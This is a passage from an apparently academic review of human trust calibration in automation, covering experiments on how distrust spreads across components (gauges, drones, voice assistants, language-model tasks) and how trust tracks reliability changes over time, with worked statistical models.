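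With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system, and the sample was small. Later experiments by Stephen Rice and his collaborators addressed the first problem by adding gauges. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) summarise two of them in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid, and removed the tracking task. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges and made one aid either 70% or 100% reliable, with the 100% condition providing the control that the test needs. Trust was still system-wide in both experiments.

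Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report an eight-gauge experiment in which one aid was unreliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid either raised false alarms or missed real problems. Both kinds of error affected how people treated the perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect, both when an aid raised an alarm and when it stayed silent. An assessor who tests a system only with missed problems may therefore underestimate how far distrust would spread in use.

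In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave some participants information and feedback about four aids, including which one was faulty. Their overall performance improved, but how often they agreed with each aid still showed a largely system-wide pattern.

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) repeated the test in a more realistic setting. Participants supervised four drones, each with a program that classified targets as enemy or friendly. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment, with 161 students. For some students, one drone classified only 70% of targets correctly and the other three made no errors. For the rest, none of the four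 made errors. Half the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response. Students could accept a classification without checking it or look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds.

Without this information, students who had an inaccurate drone trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. With it, they trusted the inaccurate drone less than the others. But Walliser and colleagues found that these informed students still trusted their three accurate drones less than informed students whose drones were all accurate. They also checked photographs more often and for longer. The information reduced the spread of distrust but didn't eliminate it, and according to Shaw it didn't improve performance.

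Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others in which half the participants supervised four similar drones and the rest supervised four that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust was system-wide in both groups, so making the drones look different did not make trust specific to individual drones either. Participants presumably noticed the differences but still thought of each one as another drone.

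These experiments all tested how an unreliable component affects trust in reliable ones. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) found that a reliable aid can also raise trust in an unreliable one. Nearly 300 people did a simulated search-and-rescue task with two good aids, two poor aids, or one of each. People with one of each rated the poor aid at 6.0, compared with 5.6 among people with two poor aids. They rated the good aid at 6.8, compared with 7.1 among people with two good aids, although chance could explain that second difference.

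Trust in good and poor aids differed by about 1.5 points when different people used them and by 0.8 points when the same person used both. People who used both aids could still tell them apart, but rated them more alike. This result fits the usual definition of system-wide trust, but the term leaves out that people kept more than half of the distinction.

Distrust also spreads when people only imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Compared with the control group, these participants reported less trust in the masks and in other devices on the aircraft, such as the autopilot, landing gear and seat video screen. A second study, with 120 people and a faulty low-fuel light in a rental car, gave similar results. People who reported stronger negative feelings about automation failures lost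 more trust in the devices that had not failed. Age, income and familiarity with automation did not predict this loss of trust.

These participants had never used the devices, and a passenger who doubts the landing gear can't do anything about it. The studies are useful mainly because they have proper control groups, but they provide little evidence about what a trained pilot would do.

### One voice or four

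Lopez and colleagues thought people might separate components more easily if each one seemed to be a different person. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. Students could adjust the lights themselves or delegate to a voice assistant. Half the students had a single assistant for all four rooms, while the rest had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice.

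In the first 12 trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. In the next 48, it failed 40% of the time in the living room and still worked perfectly elsewhere. After each block, students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100:

| Measure | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
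| Trust, average of other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Share of trials delegated, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Share of trials delegated, average of other three rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Both the four-voice group and the one-voice group lost trust in the living room. Trust in the other rooms rose by about 19 points in the one-voice group but did not change significantly in the four-voice group. Lopez and colleagues conclude that four voices encouraged component-specific trust and one voice encouraged system-wide trust, because the living room's failures coincided with changes in trust in every room when there was only one voice.

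But the usual kind of system-wide trust would have produced the opposite change. In the gauge and drone experiments, an unreliable component lowered trust in the others. Here it would have to have raised trust in the other rooms, perhaps because they looked good by comparison.

Lopez and colleagues cite Ross for a similar effect, but Ross's results support it only weakly. People who believed that both their aids were human trusted the good one more when the other was poor (7.2 compared with 6.7), but the difference was not statistically significant. People with robotic aids trusted the good one less when the other was poor. People also followed the good human aid slightly less often when the other was poor, although they said they trusted it more.

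Lopez and colleagues mention that the one-voice group may instead have become better calibrated. The automation in the three other rooms was always right, so trust of 46 after the first block was far too low, and the rise to 65 brought it closer to capability. They accept that this interpretation has merit but prefer their own, because trust in these rooms changed while their reliability stayed the same and another room's fell.

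That argument doesn't show which of the two readings is correct. Trust in a reliable component can rise even if its reliability stays the same, because people see more of what it does. Students heard the result of an automated adjustment only if they had delegated it. In the first block, they delegated 35% of the 12 trials for each room, so they heard about four results per room. In the second block, the one-voice group heard about 24 successes for each reliable room.

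A control group whose four rooms all stayed reliable would have shown how far experience alone raised trust, but the experiment had none. The conclusion depends heavily on what such a group would have done:

| Trust in the reliable rooms if nothing had failed | Effect of the failures with one voice | Effect of the failures with four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at about 46 in both groups | +19: system-wide | −4: roughly component-specific |
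| Rises to about 65 in both groups | 0: component-specific | −23: system-wide |
| Rises to 65 with one voice, stays at 42 with four | 0: component-specific | 0: component-specific |

The data fit all three rows. The first is the published interpretation. The second reverses its conclusion, because here the living room's failures stopped the four-voice group from gaining the trust that experience would otherwise have given them. In the third, people come to trust one assistant faster than four, and distrust does not spread in either group.

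The test found no significant difference between the one-voice and four-voice groups in how use changed, but the averages differ considerably. The one-voice group went from delegating the reliable rooms on a third of trials to delegating them on half, while the four-voice group hardly changed. With 41 people in each group, the non-significant result is poor evidence for the summary that the number of voices made no difference to use.

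Lopez and colleagues argue that because the groups' use was similar, differences in experience can't explain the difference in trust ratings. Going by the averages, however, the one-voice group saw about 24 successes in each reliable room and the four-voice group about 17. The difference in trust may have caused the difference in use, or the reverse, or each may have reinforced the other.

The experiment also shows that component-specific trust differs from high functional specificity, which requires trust to reflect what each function can do. In the second block, the reliable rooms' capability exceeded the living room's by 40 points. The one-voice group, whose pattern of trust was supposedly worse, distinguished the rooms better. Its trust differed by 44 points, compared with 18 for the four-voice group. Its mean absolute trust gap across the four rooms was also smaller, at 36 points compared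 with 53. These gaps are approximate because the students were not estimating percentages.

An assessor therefore needs to examine both the change in trust and its final level. If people start out distrusting a component that works perfectly, leaving that distrust unchanged is not a good outcome.

### When other components' failures are evidence

When someone has seen little of a function, the performance of the rest of the system may be their best evidence of how that function will perform. Distrust that spreads to it from other parts of the system is therefore not necessarily a mistake, although researchers often treat it as one.

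Suppose a system's functions are right 75% of the time on average, and a new function has succeeded in 5 of its first 10 trials. An estimate of 50% would take 10 trials too seriously, since a function that is really right 75% of the time will sometimes have a run like that. An estimate of 75% would ignore the function's own record. A sensible estimate lies between them:

Estimate = w × the function's own success rate + (1 − w) × the system average

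The weight w depends on how noisy each source is. If p is the average reliability, a success rate based on n trials varies around the function's true reliability with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. The system average is an imperfect guide too, because the functions' true reliabilities vary around it. Call that variance σ². Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives:

w = n ÷ (n + k), where k = p(1 − p) ÷ σ²

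Statisticians call this shrinkage. The number k is how many trials it takes for the function's own record to count as much as the system average. If average reliability is 75% and the standard deviation across functions is 10 percentage points, k is 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1², or about 19. (A more exact calculation subtracts 1 from k, which changes the weights by only about 0.01.) The weight on the function's own record is then 0.35 after 10 trials and 0.73 after 50. The estimate for the function that succeeded in 5 of 10 trials is 66%. If it continued to 50 trials and succeeded in 25 across all 50 trials, the estimate would fall to 57%.

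How much a person should borrow depends strongly on how different they expect the functions to be:

| Standard deviation between functions | k | Weight on own record after 10 trials | Weight after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 208 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 10 points | 19 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 25 points | 3 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Someone who supervises four copies of the same drone has good reason to expect only small differences between them, and so to treat an error by one as evidence about all four. There is much less reason to treat an error by either an autopilot or a seat video screen as evidence about the other.

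Borrowing produces spillover because people learn the system average from the same functions they are judging. Suppose a person has seen 10 trials of each of four functions, and one function's success rate turns out to be 40 points lower than they had thought. The average of the four falls by 10 points, so if the person gives that average a weight of 0.65, they should lower their estimates of the other three by 6.5 points. With 50 trials of each, the average would get less weight, and they should lower those estimates by less than 3 points. A very uneven record is also a sign that the functions differ more than the person had assumed, which is a reason to borrow less.

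The warranted spillover also shrinks as the number of functions grows, because each one contributes less to the average. With 10 trials of each function, the same 40-point fall in one function would justify a 13-point drop in the other if there were two, but only about a 3-point drop in each of the others if there were eight. Spillover is therefore easier to justify for Keller and Rice's participants, who had two gauges, than for people who distrusted seven perfect aids because of an eighth.

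Experience should also make trust more specific, and the experiments give some support for this. Lopez and colleagues identified only three multi-day studies of multi-component systems, and those are among the few that found component-specific trust. Participants in most of the other studies used the system for less than an hour. The longer studies differed in other ways too, so experience may not fully explain their results.

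Borrowing can't explain every result. The informed students in the drone experiment had been told that three of the drones were always right. Unless they doubted this, they had no need to estimate those drones' accuracy from the fourth, and their extra checking was wasted effort. Borrowing also can't explain a rise in trust like the one in the one-voice group, because a failure in one room should lower a person's estimate of the others or leave it unchanged.

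### Components that depend on one another

A failure in one component is also evidence about other components that share a cause of failure with it. Suppose lane keeping and cruise control use the same camera. Cruise control keeps a safe gap in 97 of 100 encounters when the camera is clean and 60 of 100 when it is dirty. Lane keeping then fails on a bend. A dirty camera causes 30% of such failures, and worn paint causes the rest. The driver should now expect cruise control to succeed in 0.7 × 97 + 0.3 × 60, or about 86 of 100 encounters. Lowering trust in cruise control by 11 points, from 97, is correct even though cruise control has not failed.

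A driver who knew the cause could calibrate trust even more accurately. If the camera is dirty, trust in cruise control should fall to 60, and if the paint is worn, it should stay at 97. The figure of 86 is right on average but too high in the first case and too low in the second, so a display that identified the cause would help more than advice to treat the functions separately.

Components may also depend on each other because one uses another's output. Suppose one program finds the bags in an X-ray image and another labels their contents. If the first finds 80% of bags correctly, and the second is right on 95% of those and none of the others, the final label is right on 76% of bags. If the first program gets worse, users should trust the final label less, but they shouldn't trust the second program less in other systems, because it is as capable as before. A researcher who asks people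 about "the labelling program" has to specify whether they should judge the final label or the program's own ability.

Lopez and colleagues point out that system-wide trust can be safer than component-specific trust. If a processing plant is safe only when every subsystem works, an operator should stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable. However, this argument is about use rather than trust. The operator can shut down a pump because another subsystem is unreliable and still correctly believe that the pump works.

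These examples also suggest that operators in Muir and Moray's study who extended their distrust to other functions of the same component, but not to other components, may have been interpreting the evidence well. Functions of one component are likely to share parts and causes of failure, while independent components by definition don't. Whether a spread of distrust is a failure of specificity depends on how the components are connected and what the users knew about those connections.

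### One language model, many tasks

A chatbot has no visible components. The same program corrects grammar, plans trips and does arithmetic, and nothing in its text box separates these abilities. Users have to decide which tasks are similar enough that success at one suggests success at another.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans use one simulated AI assistant for three kinds of task. The assistant was scripted to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about images. Participants did 10 trials of each task, in random order. They estimated the assistant's chance of being right before each task and after every trial, and they always saw the correct answer.

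People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Part of this could reflect general optimism, since some people rate everything highly. But the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the participant's own estimate was left out of the analysis. Optimism can't explain that result, because task order was randomised.

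Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as a departure from rationality. Their benchmark is a user who ignores the earlier task completely, which is questionable. When a new task begins, the user has seen no trials of it, so the task's own record has a weight of 0 and the user has to judge the AI's accuracy from other evidence. If accuracy on different tasks varies by similar amounts, the right carry-over depends on how strongly accuracy on one task correlates with accuracy on another across AI systems. A carry-over of 3 points in 10 is about right if the correlation is 0.3, and complete resetting is right only if the correlation is 0.

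Carrying beliefs over from one task to the next made people less accurate in this experiment. The three accuracy levels were fixed at 30%, 60% and 90%, and each was used once, so the task after the 90% one always had lower accuracy and the task after the 30% one always had higher accuracy. High accuracy on one task therefore predicted lower accuracy on the next. Participants had no way of knowing this, so it would be unfair to call their guesses irrational on this basis.

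Participants' slow learning within each task is harder to justify. An ideal learner changes their estimate after each trial by the difference between the outcome and the estimate, divided by a number that grows with experience. This is the borrowing formula applied one trial at a time. With k at 19 and a starting estimate of 75%, a first failure should lower the estimate by 75/20, or about 4 points. Biswas and colleagues worked out each person's equivalent of k from what that person said they would believe after one more success or failure. Participants then changed their estimates only about half as much as their own answers implied, so the expectation they brought from the previous task lasted longer than it should have.

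People do not always generalise from a system's performance on one task to its performance on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, was unlikely to affect what they expected of its arithmetic. A statistical model trained on the judgements predicted that people would change their estimate in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

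People divide a language model's abilities into kinds, even though it has no visible components, but their divisions may not match the model's. In one case that Vafa and colleagues describe, people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. In another, a model correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match but failed on an almost identical problem.

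A better model can therefore produce worse results in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user correctly judges that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second is good at all mathematics. If the user gives the second model equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable problems, it will get a third of them wrong, while the first model, given only arithmetic, will make no mistakes.

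Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, using their statistical model to predict what people would expect of each. When a wrong answer was no worse than a missed opportunity, people's expectations matched GPT-4 better than any other model. When a user would need to be 99% confident before relying on an answer, they matched GPT-4 worst, because people became too confident about questions it couldn't answer. The differences at that level were small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392. All eight models are old, and people have had more practice with such systems, so the ranking is of little use now.

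In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people draw these boundaries where they do because they expect an AI system to find the same things hard that humans do. In their experiments, ChatGPT answered 82% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many humans could solve it. But people predicting its answers expected it to do worse on problems that humans find hard, and they lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

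This rule works for judging people, because someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at algebra too. In a related contrast, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other humans' choices much more accurately than an AI system's.

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. The other group saw stranger mistakes, such as answering that question by recommending baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless. Trust fell 75% more among people who saw the strange mistakes, and fewer of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% compared with 49%). Most of the chatbot's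 answers were highly useful, so a strange mistake was a poor guide to its other answers.

How human-like a system seems can affect how far people generalise. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people decided 60 times whether to delegate a mathematics problem to an AI system or a human, and saw the result each time. The AI was right on 66% of both easy and hard problems. Humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. For some participants the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, while for others it was a plain "black box". At the end, 34% of people with the human-like version chose the AI for both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of people with the black box.

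Lopez and colleagues had hoped that human-like voices would help people keep components apart. A human-like assistant could either separate functions or join them if it encourages people to assume a single level of ability behind each name. Four names might then separate four functions, while one name for a chatbot that does everything would join functions that have little in common. Neither experiment compared several named assistants with a single black box, which would show whether the names or the separation helped people distinguish components.

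## Testing whether trust keeps up with changes over time and situation

A driver who judges lane keeping and cruise control separately still has to notice when either gets better or worse. Temporal specificity involves two abilities: adjusting trust after seeing the results of a change, and anticipating the change from the situation. A person may have only one of these abilities. When a car drives into fog, for example, one driver trusts lane keeping less after it wanders on two bends, while another trusts it less on seeing the fog.

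### How to test following and anticipation

To test whether trust follows changes in reliability, researchers change a system's reliability at a planned point, usually without warning, and ask participants to rate their trust several times before and after the change. Like the test for component-specific trust, this test needs a control group whose system does not change. To test whether people anticipate differences in reliability between situations, researchers describe several situations or let people drive through them, and collect each rating before the system has succeeded or failed in that situation. If a driver gives the rating after the first failure in fog, researchers can't tell whether the driver reacted to the fog or to the failure.

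A single rating at the end of a session does not measure whether trust keeps up with changes over time or situation. Someone who rates their trust in lane keeping at 70 after an hour may have trusted it at that level throughout, or their trust may have dropped to 30 after a failure and then recovered.

The timing of the rating can reverse a finding. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that disagreed about whether early or late failures do more harm to trust. In one, participants filled in a questionnaire at the end, and late failures appeared worse, perhaps because people remembered them best. In the other, the researchers added up changes in trust during the session, and early failures appeared worse. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that this session ended too soon to capture the full effect of a late failure. In their own driving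 experiment, they compared ratings just before and just after a failure, and found that trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment set the pattern for later tests of whether trust keeps up with changes. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials, spread over three days. Trust rose steadily while the plant ran normally, fell when a fault occurred, and then recovered. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

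A regression on the current trial showed that trust depended on whether a fault had occurred and on how efficiently the plant turned input into output. But such a regression has no memory, so it cannot describe a recovery. Lee and Moray therefore added the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation, which in words is:

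Trust now = φ₁ × previous trust + A₁ × (performance now + φ₂ × previous performance) + A₂ × (fault now + φ₃ × previous fault) + random noise

A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the φ terms determine how much of the past carries over. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, and a fault lasting one trial lowers trust by 2 points at once. If performance stays the same, trust will still be 1.2 points lower one trial later, 0.7 points lower after two trials and 0.4 points lower after three.

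Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation does not explain why these influences should simply add up, and that it applies only where a researcher can define performance and faults as Lee and Moray did. The equation also leaves out anticipation, because every input is something that has already happened. If an operator's trust fell because a pump made an unfamiliar sound, the drop would appear in the equation only as random error.

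If a fault disappears after one trial, trust that takes four trials to return is too low for a while. But slow recovery is not necessarily a mistake, because operators can't see at once that the fault has gone for good, and some caution is right if faults tend to recur. We can't tell from the ratings whether recovery was too slow, because a trust rating of 6 out of 10 has no obvious equivalent in litres of juice.

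The later experiments in the thesis show why researchers should not use operators' reliance on automation as a measure of changes in their trust. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Suppose two operators rate their trust in a pump controller at 7, and a fault lowers both ratings to 6. If their self-confidence ratings are 5 and 6.5, the first will leave the controller on and the second will switch to manual control. A researcher who recorded only use would wrongly conclude that the first operator's trust had not changed and that the second had lost all trust.

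Lee combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias towards manual or automatic control in a time-series model. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. In a further experiment, it also described operators' use of the controllers under different faults. Operators checked more often on automation they distrusted, which gave them more evidence about it than switching it off would have.

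Balfe and colleagues note that participants in the pasteurisation studies turned to the automation when they could no longer manage by hand, for instance during faults. Their use of the automation could therefore rise while its capability fell, because it became useful to them just when it was least reliable.

### Malfunctions and take-over requests on the road

Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University applied the same method to automated driving in two simulator experiments published in 2019. They distinguished two events that interrupt an automated drive. In a take-over request, the car reaches a known limit, such as a type of road it was not built for, and hands control back to the driver. A malfunction is an unpredicted error in conditions the system should handle. In the experiments, the car responded to a malfunction by signalling, slowing down and stopping at the side of the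 motorway.

In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove and overtook other vehicles. After each overtaking, they rated their trust on a short questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7. About half experienced a malfunction midway. The second experiment had 47 participants and no longer included take-over requests. Some participants learned in advance that malfunctions happen because glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, can confuse the sensors. These participants also experienced a malfunction in practice.

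| Group | Trust before the midpoint | Just after it | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Experiment 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Experiment 2, malfunction without advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Experiment 2, malfunction with advance information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Among participants who had no advance information, a malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, but trust recovered within one manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, their trust was no lower than that of the groups that had seen no malfunction. A researcher with only the final ratings would have concluded that the malfunction had not affected trust.

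The informed group's steady trust is harder to interpret. These drivers may have already expected occasional malfunctions, so they learned nothing new from one. But then the information should have lowered their trust at the start, and it did not do so significantly. They may instead have learned that malfunctions end safely, which is a good reason not to worry about them but not a reason to expect fewer. The informed group that had a malfunction also contained only 12 people, so a small drop in trust could have gone undetected.

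Trust also dipped briefly after the first take-over request. It fell again after another request near the end of the drive and had not recovered by the last rating. Whether it should have fallen depends on what the driver is trusting the car to do. A request shows that the car cannot handle the road ahead, but also that it can detect its limits and warn the driver in time. A single rating of "trust in the system" combines trust in the car's driving with trust in its warnings, although a request is a reason to lower the first and raise the second.

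Ebinger and colleagues followed trust more closely, asking 40 participants to rate it aloud eight times during each 15-minute drive in a simulated car. Participants could watch videos but had to take over when necessary. On the last drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Among the drivers who experienced the swerves early on, trust fell straight after the first. It was rising again 10 seconds after the second ended, and eventually recovered fully. The drivers also watched the road more after the failure, but this extra attention faded as quickly as it had appeared.

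The researchers regard these continual adjustments as a sign of high temporal specificity. Trust did move in the right direction when the car failed. The recovery is harder to assess, because nobody told the drivers that the fault was gone, and a car that has swerved twice in a few minutes may well swerve again. Trust that returns to its old level after a few kilometres without a swerve could be well calibrated or far too high, depending on how likely a third swerve is.

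### When reliability changes without an outright failure

Many automated systems come to make the same kinds of error slightly more or less often, which is harder to notice than a car leaving its lane. Rittenberg and colleagues (*Human Factors*, 2024) tested whether trust follows such changes. With the help of an automated aid, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of 10 points every 50 images. Participants rated their trust every 10 images and never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

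Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid got worse, it rose slightly before declining. It declined steadily even in the group whose aid got better, so some of the first group's decline may have had nothing to do with the aid's errors.

Without feedback, participants could judge the aid only by comparing its answers with their own impressions. Suppose someone working alone is right on 65% of images, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. They will agree with the aid when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 50% of images if the aid is 50% reliable and on 65% if it is 100% reliable. Each 10-point increase in reliability therefore raises the rate of agreement by only 3 points, while chance alone moves it by about 7 points in a block of 50 images. This could explain why trust did not rise, but not why it fell.

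The same calculation may help explain why trust changed more with reliability among people who were more confident in their own ability. If those people really were better at the task, they had better evidence, an advantage that high confidence without skill would not give. For someone who is right on 80% of images, each step changes the rate of agreement by 6 points.

In a follow-up experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right on 70% of images. Their trust rose as its reliability increased to 100%, then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that an improving system should be about 70% reliable before people start using it, since a worse start may do lasting damage. The advice is plausible, but a bad first impression can't fully explain the results, because during the first 50 images people trusted the 70% aid less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% aid. The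 researchers also recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the first experiment with 80 people recruited online. This time, participants answered before they saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. This let the researchers measure dependence, which they defined as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. Trust did not differ between the groups or change over the session, but dependence tended to rise when the aid improved and fall when it got worse.

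The evidence that people's behaviour followed the aid's reliability is weak, so it is not clear that behaviour and attitude responded differently. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block in one group and fell by about 3 in the other, while reliability changed by 10 points per block. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant by itself.

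Dependence could also have changed without anyone learning about the aid. A person who is right on 65% of images is wrong in 35% of their disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, but in 83% of their disagreements with an aid that is right on 90% of images. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, they will switch more often as the aid improves, because more of the disagreements will concern answers they already doubted.

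Final accuracy is even weaker evidence. It followed the aid's reliability in all these experiments except the one that started at 70%, but it would do so even if people's behaviour never changed:

Final accuracy = own accuracy + switching rate × (aid's accuracy − own accuracy)

Someone who is right on 65% of images alone might switch to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, however reliable the aid is. Their final accuracy would be 57.5% with an aid that is 50% reliable and 82.5% with one that is 100% reliable. Rising accuracy therefore shows that people used the aid, but not that they used it more as it improved.

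In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 participants after every image whether the aid had been right, using the same changes in reliability. Even with this feedback, trust did not follow the changes. People who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even though by the end it was right only half the time and the other group's aid was always right.

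### The trade-off between speed and noise

Even with perfect feedback, one outcome reveals little about a system that is usually right, so a person has to decide how much weight to give it. A simple rule moves trust part of the way towards each outcome:

New trust = old trust + a × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 100 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a is between 0 and 1. Gao and Lee used a rule of this form in a 2006 model in which trust moves part of the way towards the operator's current belief about the automation's capability. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, the model reproduces the inertia in trust that experimenters had observed.

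Suppose an aid's reliability suddenly drops from 95% to 60%, and the user's trust was 95. Each trial removes a fraction a of the remaining gap, on average, so after n trials the average gap is:

Gap = 35 × (1 − a)ⁿ

A larger a closes the gap sooner, but it also makes trust react to luck. When reliability is steady at p, each trial keeps (1 − a)² of the existing variance in trust and adds a² × p(1 − p). These balance when:

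Variance of trust = a ÷ (2 − a) × p(1 − p)

The table shows both effects for four values of a:

| Fraction a | Gap 3 trials after the drop | Gap 10 trials after the drop | Standard deviation of trust at a steady 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 33 | 29 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 25 |

When a is 0.5, a user's trust has almost caught up with a change after three trials. But when nothing is changing, trust is typically 25 points from the right level, and a single failure cuts it in half. When a is 0.1, trust is much steadier, but 12 points of overtrust remain 10 trials after a change. The best value depends on how often the system changes, so a person who expects sudden changes should use a larger a than one who expects stable performance.

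People seem to learn about an automated system's reliability at more than one speed. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that its next classification would be correct. Their estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind and never fully reached it.

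The researchers fitted eight models to each student's estimates. The most successful model overall combined two versions of the rule above, one slow and one fast. In this model, a person uses the slow estimate by default and switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. Across conditions, the slow fraction averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 and the fast fraction between 0.11 and 0.44. A model that gave every past outcome equal weight did badly, because students responded strongly to the most recent outcome.

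This arrangement eases the trade-off but does not remove it. Suppose both estimates start at 75, the fractions are 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the threshold is 30 points. After one failure, the estimates are 73 and 49, so the person keeps using the slow one. After two failures in a row, they are 71 and 32, so the person switches to the fast one and the stated estimate falls by about 40 points. This drop is useful if the system has broken down, but a system that stays 75% accurate will fail on both trials of a given pair about once in 16 times, and the person will then overreact.

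The average also hides people who did not learn at all. In one condition, reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. Among students for whom one model clearly fitted best, 47% showed no sign of updating their estimates. Many users may therefore miss a moderate, temporary decline, even when they see every outcome.

Slow learning can't explain the flat ratings that Holland and Neyedli found. Even someone who moved trust only 2% of the way towards each outcome would have finished the 300 images within about 6 points of the aid's final reliability, whatever their initial trust. Trust in the improving aid should therefore have ended almost 40 points above trust in the declining one, but it was lower.

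The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Strickland and colleagues analysed answers about the chance that the next classification would be right, which is a belief. Holland and Neyedli asked how far people agreed that they could trust the system, which is closer to an attitude. People may notice that an aid makes more errors and still say they trust it as much as before. But the students also saw reliability change more and had to think about it after every ship, so comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of the question. Asking both questions in one experiment could do so.

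### Anticipating a change from the situation

Trust learned from outcomes can keep up with a change only if the change lasts long enough for people to learn about it. Suppose a road alternates between ten bends with fresh paint, where lane keeping succeeds 95% of the time, and ten with worn paint, where it succeeds 60% of the time. A driver who moves trust a tenth of the way towards each outcome will, on average, enter each worn stretch with trust of 86, which is 26 points too high, and each fresh stretch with trust of 69, which is 26 points too low. Learning faster would widen the gap at the first bend of each stretch. If the driver moved trust halfway towards each outcome, it would average about 95 at the start of each worn stretch, which is 35 points too high. A driver who looked at the paint could have the right level of trust from the first bend.

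If an aid's successes and failures come in random order, adjusting trust to follow them makes it less accurate. For an aid that is right on 70% of cases, constant trust of 70 differs from the individual outcomes by about 46 points (the root mean square gap). Moving trust halfway towards each outcome raises the gap to 53, because the last outcome does not help predict the next. Cues that reveal which cases will fail could reduce the gap to zero.

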